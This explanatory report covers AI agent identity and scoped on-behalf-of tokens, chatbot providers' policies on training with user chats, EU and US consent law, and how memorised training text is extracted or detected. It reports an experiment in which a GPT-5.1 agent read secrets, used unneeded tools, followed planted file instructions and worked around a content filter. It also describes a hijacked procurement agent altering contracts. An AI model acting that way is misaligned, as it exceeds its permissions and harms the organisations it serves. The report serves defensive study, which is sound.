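For the policy store to apply this rule, each request has to identify both the person and the program acting for them. A delegated credential can do this. When the handler starts work on a claim, the insurer's identity server gives the assistant a token, a short signed record that names her and the assistant separately. The token also has an audience (the one system that should accept it), a scope (such as reading the files on this claim) and an expiry time, perhaps ten minutes away. The policy store checks the signature and each of these fields, then looks up whether the handler may see the file. Goel recommends replacing broad company credentials with tokens of this type, usually called on-behalf-of tokens.

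A thief who copied the token couldn't use it on the payment system or for another claim, and would have only a few minutes to use it. The insurer can also tie the token to a private key that stays with the assistant, so that a copy is useless without the key. A hijacked assistant can still misuse the token, because it holds both the token and the key legitimately. Ten minutes is long enough to send 12 files to a stranger, so limiting what the token can access protects more against hijacking than making it expire quickly.

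Separate identities also let an organisation shut down one agent without disturbing the others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that every agent have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted register, and that systems refuse any unregistered agent.

Delegation gets more complicated when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the claims assistant asks a fraud-checking agent to look at the plumber's invoice. If it forwards its own token, the fraud agent can read everything on the claim, and the policy store's log won't show which agent made a request. The claims assistant should instead ask the identity server to exchange the token for a new one that names the handler and both agents, covers only the invoice, and expires no later than the original. An agent then can't pass on more rights than it has.

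The agencies describe what may happen without such limits. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once. Other agents come to trust whatever it produces. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted agent. The agencies' remedies include expiry dates on delegations, a record of each link in the chain, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges.

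### Standards for agent identity

Most of the technology for this already exists, because companies have long had to manage access for ordinary programs. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published in February 2026, lists standards that NIST might apply to agents. Besides OAuth, these include OpenID Connect, which adds login information to OAuth, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. MCP already relies on OAuth. The planned project excludes retrieval systems and agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not cover an assistant that only searched the insurer's files and answered questions.

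In an August post, NIST wrote that organisations can already issue narrowly scoped tokens for a single audience, but that modern protocols don't automatically fix overly broad access. A company can adopt OAuth and still issue a token that grants access to everything. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes NIST's warnings in the same post against shared credentials, static tokens and too much reliance on human approval. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers.

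*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, whose access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Biometric Update also reports that stopping a confused deputy takes several of the principles together: delegation, least privilege, keeping policy separate from the agent's own decisions, and access decisions that are always the same for the same inputs. NIST admits that current standards and products don't yet satisfy all ten.

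Some of the gaps concern the handover between agents. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of the August post, lists several candidates for filling them. Transaction Tokens carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of calls, Rich Authorization Requests let a token specify detailed permissions, and AuthZEN gives programs a standard way to query an outside policy system. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that agents need finer-grained results from identity systems than current ones can deliver.

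People working on standards for AI agents disagree about how much has to change. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST received around 650 responses to the concept paper, and that more respondents wanted to extend the existing standards than to replace them. Companies have principles and a list of components, but no tested reference design from NIST. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the demonstration project as planned in November.

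### An experiment with inherited credentials

Goel, who works at Microsoft, tested how an agent behaves when it has more authority than its task requires. He gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools that let it read files, write files, run commands, make web requests and start a pipeline (a series of automated software jobs). He ran it ten times in each of four invented scenarios, and ten more times with a simple safeguard. He counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond the task, for example by reading a secret or using a powerful tool it didn't need.

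| Scenario | Safeguard | Unsafe runs out of 10, before and after | Tasks completed out of 10, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can run commands but needs only to read and write files | Allow only the tools on a list | 4, then 0 | 7, then 6 |
| A file contains planted instructions | Filter the file's content | 9, then 5 | 10, then 10 |
| Secrets sit in environment variables | Remove them | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 |
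| A pipeline script sends secrets out | Check the script against a policy | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 |

The safeguards that restricted the agent worked much better than the one that tried to recognise bad text. Filtering was also by far the slowest safeguard, adding almost 54 minutes to the measured running time because the agent kept trying to work around the missing content.

The samples are small, and every scenario is synthetic. The tool list and the filter made a difference of only four runs in ten, which could be luck. Zero unsafe runs out of ten is also compatible with a true rate as high as about one in four. The result for environment variables was nearly guaranteed, since an agent can't read a secret that isn't there, though that is also a good reason to remove the secret. Goel describes a company-wide assistant that lets employees reach files beyond their own permissions, which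 is exactly the insurer's problem, but he didn't include it in the experiment, so his figures don't show how often that happens or how well on-behalf-of tokens prevent it.

### Permissions set for each task

Noyan proposes a way to work out which permissions a task needs. It combines three controls, and each permission must pass all three.

Each department has a fixed list of the permissions its agents may ever hold. A separate model, called a classifier, reads the user's request and predicts which of these permissions it requires. An engineer's agent that has to summarise a page of the internal handbook gets permission only to read the handbook. The agent takes no part in this decision, because a compromised agent could invent reasons for needing more permissions. The last control is a list of forbidden combinations. For example, an agent that can read the customer database may not also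 send email outside the company. This guards against the well-known danger of one agent having access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send messages out.

The classifier is the weak point, since an attacker who can influence the wording of the request may cause the classifier to grant too much. The ceiling and the forbidden combinations limit the damage because neither depends on a model's output when the request is made.

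Noyan hasn't yet trained the classifier or tested the complete design. What exists is a set of 600 invented requests from six departments of a fictional software company. One call to a language model wrote the requests, and a separate call labelled each with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. A single reviewer then labelled 60 of them independently, which gave 688 decisions to compare. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.917. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

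κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. Kappa rose to 0.967 after the reviewer rechecked the disagreements. This second figure is weaker evidence because he was judging his own earlier labels with the model's reasons in front of him.

The results are worse when counted by task. Even after the review, the model's labels matched exactly for only 85% of the requests, so about one task in seven would have started with at least one wrong permission. Most of the errors withheld a permission the task needed, which is safer than granting an unneeded one but would still annoy the staff. The model wrongly withheld 4.4% of needed permissions and granted 0.2% of unneeded ones.

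Noyan also reports that requests exceeding a department's ceiling fell from 46 to 3 after the company revised its policy. Several of the revisions raised the ceilings, so the drop is less reassuring than it sounds. Engineering, security and data staff, for instance, gained permission to have their agents read email. The exercise is useful for finding tasks that a policy doesn't cover, but a company that changes its policy too readily to suit invented requests will grant permissions that its real staff never use.

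### Whether anyone can know a task's needs in advance

For many tasks, the access an agent needs becomes clear only during the work. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and Noyan concedes that his design doesn't solve this. In his example, an agent investigating a fault reads a ticket, learns from it that it has to inspect some code, and then finds that it has to run the code. A classifier given only the original request would either block the work halfway or grant so much access at the start that it would hardly limit the agent.

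One reply is that an imperfect limit is still worth having. Nobody can predict which files the agent will need to read to find a fault, but it probably won't need to post in the company's chat channels, so the insurer can withhold that permission from the start.

The insurer can also define which files the task needs by a rule instead of a list. Suppose the plumber's invoice mentions an earlier repair at the same house, and the assistant needs a thirteenth file, the record of the previous claim. If the rule allows any file belonging to the same policyholder, the software can grant the request by looking up who owns the policy, without relying on the assistant's explanation of why it needs the file. The rule allows access to somewhat more than 12 files, but far fewer than 40,000. According to @IT, NIST's August post mentions a related idea, a "flight plan" that limits what the agent may do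 and that a person approves in advance.

Weng and colleagues propose a stricter system, in which a member of staff signs the sequence of steps beforehand and the software refuses any action that doesn't fit the current step. They accept that this excludes agents that are free to explore their tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which would rule out most medical claims.

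How much the objection matters therefore depends on the work. Household claims resemble one another, and after a few thousand of them the insurer should have a fair idea of which files a burst-pipe claim requires. Programming and fault-finding are much less predictable, so a limit on that work will either be loose or block legitimate actions. The insurer could test its own limit with the observe-only mode in Noyan's design, where the agent keeps its department's full permissions while the software records every action the tighter limit would have refused. After a month, the insurer could see how often the limit would have stopped legitimate work. Observe-only mode would give no protection during that month, though, and neither Noyan nor Goel has published such a count from a working company.

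## Using people's chats and files to train models

A contract can stop a provider from training on what the insurer's assistant sends, but people who use chatbots through personal accounts get only the provider's consumer terms. The largest American providers now train on these users' conversations by default. To judge whether the users have agreed to that, it helps to separate training from the provider's other uses of the same text.

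### Five uses of one conversation

If a claims handler pastes a customer's medical report into her own ChatGPT account to get a summary, OpenAI may use that conversation in five ways.

| Use | What happens to the report | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | The model reads it in the context window and writes a summary, with its parameters unchanged | The model keeps nothing that needs undoing |
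| Retention | The provider stores the report, the request and the summary | Yes, by deleting the copies, though legal holds and safety flags can prevent this |
| Human review | An employee or contractor reads the conversation and may grade the answer | The provider can delete its copy, but the reader still knows what it said |
| Memory | Software saves notes about the handler and adds them to the context window of her later chats | Yes, by deleting the notes or switching memory off |
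| Training | The developer adjusts a model's parameters using the text | Deleting the chat keeps it out of later training, but doesn't change a model already trained on it |

Memory and training are easy to confuse, because in both cases the chatbot seems to have learned something. If ChatGPT mentions next week that the handler works in insurance, software has probably put a saved note in the context window. That note appears only in her chats, whereas training changes a model that everyone uses.

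OpenAI also has separate settings for memory, under "Personalization", and training, under "Data controls", so someone who switches off one may still have the other on. Switching off training doesn't delete any chats, according to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*. A temporary chat avoids both memory and training, but Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* notes that OpenAI may still review it for abuse and generally keeps it for 30 days.

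Human reviewers may read chats for training and for other purposes, such as checking for abuse. Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*, a Czech account of an investigation by the news site 404 Media, describes outside contractors who grade ChatGPT's answers so that later versions flatter users less. They see the prompts and a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can hint at where the user lives and what they have asked before. OpenAI first uses software to remove personal details, but admits that it can miss unusual ones. Switching off training keeps new chats out of this grading, but not out of abuse reviews. Google can keep chats that reviewers have read for three years, even if users delete their history.

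Some providers also use people's chats for purposes other than training. Meta has used chats with its assistant to target advertising since December 2025, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, published in September 2026.

### What six developers' policies allow

The most thorough comparison of providers' terms is *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and by some estimates their chatbots have nearly 90% of the American market.

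The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links. They also opened an account with each chatbot to find documents that the policy didn't mention. This gave them 28 documents, including help pages. They then coded the text by marking each passage with categories such as "retention" or "data sharing". They took most of the categories from California's consumer privacy law and a few from European law, and added others for practices specific to language models. A second member of the team checked each person's coding. They avoided using language models for this work.

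All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is weaker because its privacy policy doesn't mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in Amazon's chat interface, and their own summary table marks the company "Not Specified". Amazon, Google and OpenAI also reserved the right to train on uploaded files, while Microsoft excluded their contents.

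The study found that every developer seemed to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI had the most open-ended terms. Google deleted ordinary Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users could change this to 3 or 36 months.

Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Google said it trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did so because, they report, these companies accepted users from the age of 13 and described no special treatment for them. The inference is doubtful for Amazon, since the researchers' summary table lists it as not allowing children's accounts. Microsoft excluded logged-in users under 18 from training. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, although it didn't check ages at sign-up.

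Some of the training data came from other products. Microsoft listed data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with advertisements. Meta used posts, photos and captions, but not private messages. Either company could therefore have trained its chatbot on data from people who had never used it.

The study is good evidence of what users have supposedly agreed to. Its main limit is that it describes policies, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and not what the companies did. Lawyers write "may" to keep options open, and a developer might train on much less than its terms allow. King and colleagues accept that companies may remove more personal data than they disclose. But they also write that the companies are training on conversations unless their policies expressly rule it out, and a policy containing "may" cannot establish that.

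### Providers' terms in 2026

Defaults on personal accounts have barely changed since then. The table combines the settings that Engadget described in late September 2026 with the exceptions in the providers' terms and in Business Today's November article *Can people at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft read your AI chats?*

| Chatbot | Trains on personal chats by default? | How to refuse | What refusing leaves in place |
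|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone" | Earlier chats, and any chat the user gives feedback on |
| Claude | Yes | Switch off model improvement under "Privacy" | Chats flagged for safety, and any the user gives feedback on |
| Gemini | Yes | Switch off "Keep Activity" | Chats with feedback, and 72 hours' storage of every chat |
| Copilot | Yes for text, no for voice | Switch off "Training on conversation activity" | Earlier chats, and use for advertising |
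| Grok | Yes, along with public posts on X | Switch off data sharing in X's settings | Models already trained |
| Meta AI | Yes | No way in the US; an objection form in the UK and EU | In the US, everything |

Paying for a personal account doesn't change the default. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists Plus and Pro alongside the free plan as accounts whose data OpenAI uses for training unless the user opts out. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or the API, though organisations can choose to share their API data for each project. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which consumers have to look for a protection that businesses get by default.

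Whether a company may train on a coding session depends more on the user's account than on the product. If a programmer runs Claude Code from a personal Max plan, the consumer terms apply, and Anthropic may train on the session, including any of her employer's source code. If she uses her employer's commercial account instead, Anthropic doesn't train on the session by default. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as it stood in August 2026, says that individual users switch off training for Codex tasks in the same way as for chats.

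Anthropic used to be the exception among the large developers. An older version of its *Privacy Policy* promised not to train on users' conversations unless the company had flagged them for safety, or the user had reported them or opted in. In August 2025 the company reversed this for its Free, Pro and Max plans. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training, after which they had to choose before they could continue. Users who refuse training keep the old 30-day retention period instead of the new five-year one. The change covered only new or resumed chats, but the company counts the entire conversation as training data, so reopening a chat from 2024 seems to bring its older messages under the new terms.

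Users do have a choice, as the company says, but Wheeler (2025) classes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, a note for a project that records changes to online terms. The policy's wording supports her, because it permits training "unless you opt out".

A smaller update to Anthropic's privacy policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It adds details about connected apps and checks on a user's age or identity, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of companies' terms, shows two additions that matter at work. Anthropic may link an account opened with an employer's email address to that employer's enterprise account, and users are responsible for having the right to share whatever they upload or let Claude retrieve.

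Files that reach Claude through a connector are somewhat better protected from use in training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes raw content from services such as Google Drive, but includes anything the user copies into the chat. The medical report therefore stays out of training if the handler connects the folder holding it, but its text may be used if she pastes it into the chat.

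### Four hard cases for consent

**Giving feedback can override a training opt-out.** The handler has switched off training, but she clicks the thumbs-down when ChatGPT gets a date wrong in its summary of the medical report. OpenAI may now train on the whole conversation, including the report. Anthropic's consumer terms are similar, and let it keep the conversation for up to five years. The limit was ten years in the terms Mireshghallah and Li read in 2025. They add that Anthropic offered no way to withdraw feedback.

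Unlike a user who never found the setting, she did act, but she only expressed an opinion about one date. If a notice beside the button told her that clicking would hand over the whole conversation, her click could reasonably be treated as consent. Without a notice, it's hard to see how a complaint about an answer could cancel an explicit refusal. Providers could avoid the problem by collecting only the answer she rated and asking separately for the rest.

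Feedback can also remove protections on business accounts. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may train on chats that a customer reports through the thumbs buttons. Under those standard terms, an insurer that thinks its data is excluded from training could lose that protection for a conversation when a claims handler clicks thumbs down on an answer. Its lawyers should ask for a clause that also excludes chats reported as feedback.

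**An employee on a personal account.** If the handler uses her own account and leaves training on, she may have consented for herself. But the report belongs to a customer, who gave it to the insurer to settle a claim, and neither of them agreed to its use in training. Anthropic's July clause makes the handler responsible for having permission, which may determine whom the insurer can blame but doesn't give the customer any say.

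A man asks a chatbot how to help his sister, who has just been diagnosed with schizophrenia. He describes her symptoms, her job and the town where she lives. He has read the terms carefully and is happy for the provider to train on his chats. His sister has no account, so she has no settings to change, and she probably doesn't know the chat exists.

Removing names before training would help. Of the six developers in the Stanford study, only Microsoft's policies described removing names, addresses and similar details from chats. Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. But King and colleagues point out that the context of a chat can reveal more than the fact of an illness, and a filter that removes the sister's name may leave her job and her town. Improving the man's settings page would not solve this, because he cannot consent for her.

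**Chats deleted after a training run** Suppose a user describes her divorce to a chatbot in March, the developer trains a model on that month's chats in May, and she deletes the conversation in June. Under Anthropic's terms, a deleted chat will not go into future training, so a model trained in September should not include it. The model trained in May stays as it was. Tom's Guide reports that deletion at OpenAI doesn't cover information the company has already de-identified, so a version of the chat separated from her account could survive.

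A user can withdraw consent, but only for the future. Someone who switches off training today should also delete any old chats she wants kept out of training, because OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations. No privacy setting removes a chat's influence from a finished model, and whether a developer can do so is a technical problem.

### Whether an opt-out default counts as consent

The case against opt-out defaults, which King and colleagues and Mireshghallah and Li both make in their own ways, can be set out as an argument:

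1. Someone consents to a use of her data only if she knows about it, can realistically refuse, and does something that expresses agreement.
2. Under an opt-out default, the provider trains on the chats of everyone who does nothing.
3. Many of those people don't know about the setting, or don't understand what it allows.
4. The provider cannot tell them apart from the people who know about it and don't mind.
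5. The provider therefore cannot treat doing nothing as consent.

Much depends on how many users don't know that their chats may be used for training. King and colleagues needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices. They also cite research showing that people rarely read privacy policies, that reading them all would take hundreds of hours, and that most people leave default settings alone. These findings make widespread ignorance very likely, but they don't measure what chatbot users know. Mireshghallah and Li cite a study in which users wrongly believed that a paid subscription guaranteed the security of their data. A more direct test would ask a sample of users whether training is on for their account, and then check the setting.

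Anthropic made every existing user choose, but the design of its pop-up weakens any claim that it didn't rely on inaction. According to techyes, a technology news site, the pop-up had a large "Accept" button, with smaller text below about training and a switch already set to "On". A person who clicked "Accept" to get on with her work did act, but showed only that she wanted to keep using Claude. Two equally prominent buttons, with neither preselected, would have met the objection and taken users almost no extra time.

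It seems fair to ask for clearer agreement to training on chats than to most product defaults. A chatbot doesn't have to train on a conversation to answer it, and the conversation may be about the user's debts or marriage. These differences bear on another objection, that the argument would also imply people are wronged each time they accept a default, which they do in nearly every product and which hardly anyone would say wrongs them.

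Still, the argument shows only that many users have not consented to training on their data. It leaves open whether the training harms them and whether providers can justify it in some other way.

### Developers' reasons for using real conversations

Developers mainly claim that real conversations contain problems their own staff wouldn't think of. The March 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that shared content makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Anthropic says that real chats help it recognise scams and abuse while flagging fewer harmless conversations. In a policy that King and colleagues quote, Microsoft argues that more varied conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultures.

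These benefits are plausible, and the one about safety deserves some weight, because a classifier trained only on invented examples could easily mistake a nurse's question about overdoses for a threat. But a provider could also cite these benefits when asking users for permission. Cnews.cz puts ChatGPT's users at 900 million, so if only 1% agreed, OpenAI would still have the conversations of 9 million people.

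A developer could reply that volunteers are not typical users. They might be younger or more technical, and a model trained on their chats might serve everyone else worse. This is a good objection to relying on volunteers alone, but an opt-out sample is also skewed, because it leaves out most business users and the careful users who find the setting and opt out. Developers could partly correct the bias among volunteers by paying people from under-represented groups to take part.

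Anthropic developed its models for years without training on consumer chats by default, which is evidence against the claim that default training is indispensable. But it gave up a policy that privacy-minded customers liked, which suggests that it expected to gain something. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how large the improvement would be, so nobody outside the company can weigh the benefit against the loss of privacy.

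Developers also say that training doesn't store people's words in the way critics fear. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that models learn patterns and do not hold text like a database. Mireshghallah and Li, in a paper subtitled "Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!", partly agree. They think researchers have exaggerated the danger of models repeating text from pre-training, but they take fine-tuning more seriously because it often uses people's own data. They mainly argue that a chat can harm its author even if the model retains none of it. Thieves may steal the provider's stored copy, an agent may pass the contents to someone else, or a model may infer a person's location from apparently harmless details.

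Research on AI and privacy has concentrated on two risks and neglected others, according to a classification of 1,322 papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Leakage of training data accounted for 48.4% of the papers and the direct exposure of chats for 43.6%. Less than 8% dealt with the remaining risks, and only 2.0% with leaks through agents.

The count shows where researchers have worked, but not that they chose badly. Showing that would require an estimate of the harm from each kind of leak, which a list of known incidents can't provide because many leaks never become public. The paper also concedes that much of the work on exposed chats concerns cryptographic and decentralised methods, which do little about unclear consent or court orders. Still, its argument changes what a user should worry about. If the handler opts out of training, she removes one way the medical report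 could leak, but the stored copy is still on OpenAI's servers.

### Legitimate interest and consent in the EU

Most sign-up screens don't meet the European legal standard for consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a clear affirmative act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, so an opt-out default is not valid consent in the EU.

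Consent is only one of six legal bases the GDPR allows for using personal data. Another is legitimate interest, under which a company may use the data without asking permission if it has a good enough reason and people's rights don't outweigh it. King and colleagues found that every developer in their study that mentioned the GDPR claimed this basis. Anthropic's policy relies on both consent and legitimate interest, and its July 2026 version adds "scientific research" for training. The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for research but doesn't include it among the six bases.

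The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained how this applies to AI in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. A developer has to pass three tests:

1. **Interest.** The developer must have a lawful purpose that is clearly described and real, not speculative. Improving a chatbot or detecting fraud can qualify.
2. **Necessity.** No less intrusive method would achieve the purpose. If a developer could do as well with volunteers' chats or with anonymised ones, it fails here.
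3. **Balance.** The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's interest. This depends on how sensitive the data is, what people could reasonably expect, and what safeguards the developer has added.

The Board does not accept that people expect a use just because a privacy policy discloses it, but it counts an easy way to object as a safeguard, particularly if the developer goes further than the law requires. An opt-out switch can therefore help a provider in Europe even though it does not prove consent. In recommendations published in June 2025, France's data protection regulator also accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for developing AI if the developer adds suitable safeguards.

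Training on health data is harder to justify. The GDPR prohibits its use unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent, and legitimate interest isn't one. The man who wrote about his sister's schizophrenia can't give explicit consent on her behalf. A provider that trains on millions of chats will almost certainly take in cases like hers, and filtering can remove some of them but not all.

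Regulators and courts have not settled how strictly to apply the legal tests for training on personal data. In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine for OpenAI. Cnews.cz reports that €9 million of this was for processing users' data without a proper legal basis. OpenAI challenged the decision in court, so the fine alone is a poor guide to what judges will require. Ireland's regulator took X to court in 2024 over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, but the case ended without a ruling on the legal basis when X agreed not to use the disputed data. In May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. After a summary examination, the court accepted legitimate interest as Meta's legal basis. Training on public posts is easier for developers to justify than training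 on private chats, because people who post publicly already expect strangers to read what they write.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that developers may rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI systems, subject to the balancing test, extra safeguards and an unconditional right to object. The Board already accepts legitimate interest in suitable cases, so the amendment would change less than it seems to. It would make a court less likely to reject that basis outright, but parties could still argue about necessity and balance. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the amendment before it becomes law.

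### Changed terms under US law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so American users have mostly had to rely on companies keeping their promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, an education company that had promised not to share customers' data, then rewritten its policy and applied the new version to data it already held. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow training on users' data could also be unfair or deceptive.

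Anthropic avoided the clearest violation in its 2025 change by announcing it, giving users several weeks to respond, and not training on old chats unless someone resumed them. Training on a resumed chat is closer to a violation, because its early messages were written when the company promised not to train on them without permission. Whether a notice months or years later is enough probably depends on how clearly it explained that those messages were included.

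This kind of law protects people when a company breaks a promise, but it does little when the company never made one. A provider that announced from the start that it would train on everything, with no way to refuse, would not have deceived anyone. California's law goes further by giving residents rights to see, correct and delete their data, though it doesn't require a company to ask before training. King and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no FTC privacy action against a large language-model developer. They want Congress to pass a federal law and policymakers to make training opt-in. An opt-in rule would settle the feedback case and change the default on the handler's personal account, but it would not help the customer whose report she pasted in, or the sister.

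## What a model retains of its training data

Anthropic's claim that models learn patterns instead of holding text fairly describes what happens to most training text, but researchers have recovered exact passages from trained models and, in a few cases, nearly whole books. If a provider trains on a customer's medical report, the harm to her depends partly on whether the model learns only patterns from the report or retains its exact words.

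### Memorisation and its lookalikes

A model that has memorised a training text has kept enough of it for someone to reproduce the text later or detect that it was in the training data. A correct answer doesn't prove memorisation, even if the answer appears in the training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training document that contains the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that outputs this 31-digit number may have stored the document, or it may have learned to multiply from other documents.

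Personal facts are harder to judge. Suppose the provider trained its model on a chat in which Helen Marsh, one of the insurer's customers, said where she works. A stranger later asks the chatbot where she works, and it correctly answers "the county hospital".

The stranger may have pasted in an email with Marsh's job title at the bottom, and the model may only have repeated it from its context window. *TRAP* (2026), a study of memorisation in fine-tuned models, rules this out with a "closed-book" test, which removes the source document before asking the question. But the model could still have guessed if, say, the stranger mentioned that Marsh is a nurse in a town with one hospital. Asking about invented nurses in the same town would show how often the model names the hospital anyway. The hospital's website might also list Marsh among its staff, in which case the model may have memorised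 her employer from that page rather than from her chat.

A second model that went through the same training without the chat helps show whether the first model learned the hospital's name from it. *TRAP* splits its data in two and fine-tunes one model on each half, so each model is the comparison for the other's records. If only the model trained on Marsh's chat names the hospital, the chat is probably the reason. If both models name it, leaving out her chat would not have protected her, although she may still dislike a chatbot telling strangers where she works.

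Morris and colleagues measure the difference in bits, using a reference model to represent the general pattern. In simplified form, the amount that a model has memorised about a text *x* is

*m*(*x*) = max(0, log₂ *p*(*x*) − log₂ *p*ᵣ(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the trained model gives the text and *p*ᵣ(*x*) is the probability from the reference model. If the reference model gives "the county hospital" a probability of 1/16 and the trained model gives it 1/2, the trained model has memorised 3 bits, because the answer has become eight times as likely. If both give it 1/2, the model has memorised nothing about Marsh's employer, even though it often answers correctly.

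### Extractable text

The most direct way to show that a model has memorised text is to get the model to reproduce it. Models process text in tokens, which are pieces averaging about three-quarters of a word. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, in which a researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text and gives the model the first 50. The text counts as extractable if the model continues with exactly the other 50.

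A single attempt can mislead, because chatbots usually choose each token partly at random and may give a different continuation next time. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore measures how likely someone is to obtain the text in a given number of attempts. If one attempt reproduces it with probability *q*, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

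*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

For example, with *q* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the probability of failing every time is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of success. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of attempts needed:

*n* ≥ log(1 − *P*) / log(1 − *q*)

A 90% chance would take about 2,300 attempts, which is tedious for a person but easy for a program.

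The probability *q* is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens. If the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 87%, *q* is 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.001. Long passages are therefore hard to reproduce exactly even when the model predicts each token well, and short strings such as phone numbers are easier. The formula gives only the chance that the right text appears among the attempts. Someone who generates 1,000 phone numbers, one of them correct, still has to work out which one it is.

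Extraction can also succeed by coincidence if the text is short or predictable. Morris and colleagues trained models on increasingly large sets of deduplicated web text. Once the sets were large enough, the models continued training passages correctly about as often as passages they had never seen, so the extractions that still succeeded came from generalisation.

### Membership inference

Training on a text can leave a detectable trace even if nobody can extract the text. Membership inference is a test of whether a particular record was in the training data, usually based on the model's loss on that record. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the text:

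*L*(*x*) = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*xₜ* | earlier tokens)

where *T* is the number of tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a low loss on Marsh's letter suggests that the developer trained on it. But the letter might be full of stock phrases that any model predicts easily. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason why the plain loss test produces so many false alarms.

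A better test compares the model's loss on a record with what the loss would have been without that record in the training data. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes the simplest version, which subtracts the loss of a single reference model. The stronger likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, uses many reference models, some trained with the record and some without it. Suppose the reference models trained on Marsh's letter mostly have losses on it between 2.0 and 2.3, and the others mostly have losses between 2.4 and 2.8. If the provider's model has a loss of 2.1, it was probably trained on the letter too.

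Average accuracy is a poor way to judge a test of whether a text was in the training data. An investigator might check 100,000 letters, 1,000 of which were in the training data, and have two tests to choose from. A test's true-positive rate is the share of training letters it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other letters it flags.

| | Broad test | Cautious test |
|---|---|---|
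| True-positive rate | 60% | 5% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 0.01% |
| Average of its accuracy on the two groups | 75% | 52.5% |
| Training letters flagged | 600 | 50 |
| Other letters flagged | 9,900 | About 10 |

The cautious test looks barely better than a coin toss, but about five in six of the letters it flags were in the training data, compared with about one in 17 for the broad test. This makes the cautious test much more useful to an investigator who wants to accuse a provider, or to an attacker who wants to know whether one named patient was in a hospital's training set. For this reason, researchers report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

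### The GPT-2 and ChatGPT extractions

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 texts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and used membership tests to pick out 1,800 that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 of these came from the training data, and some contained people's names and contact details. A few of them each appeared in only one training document.

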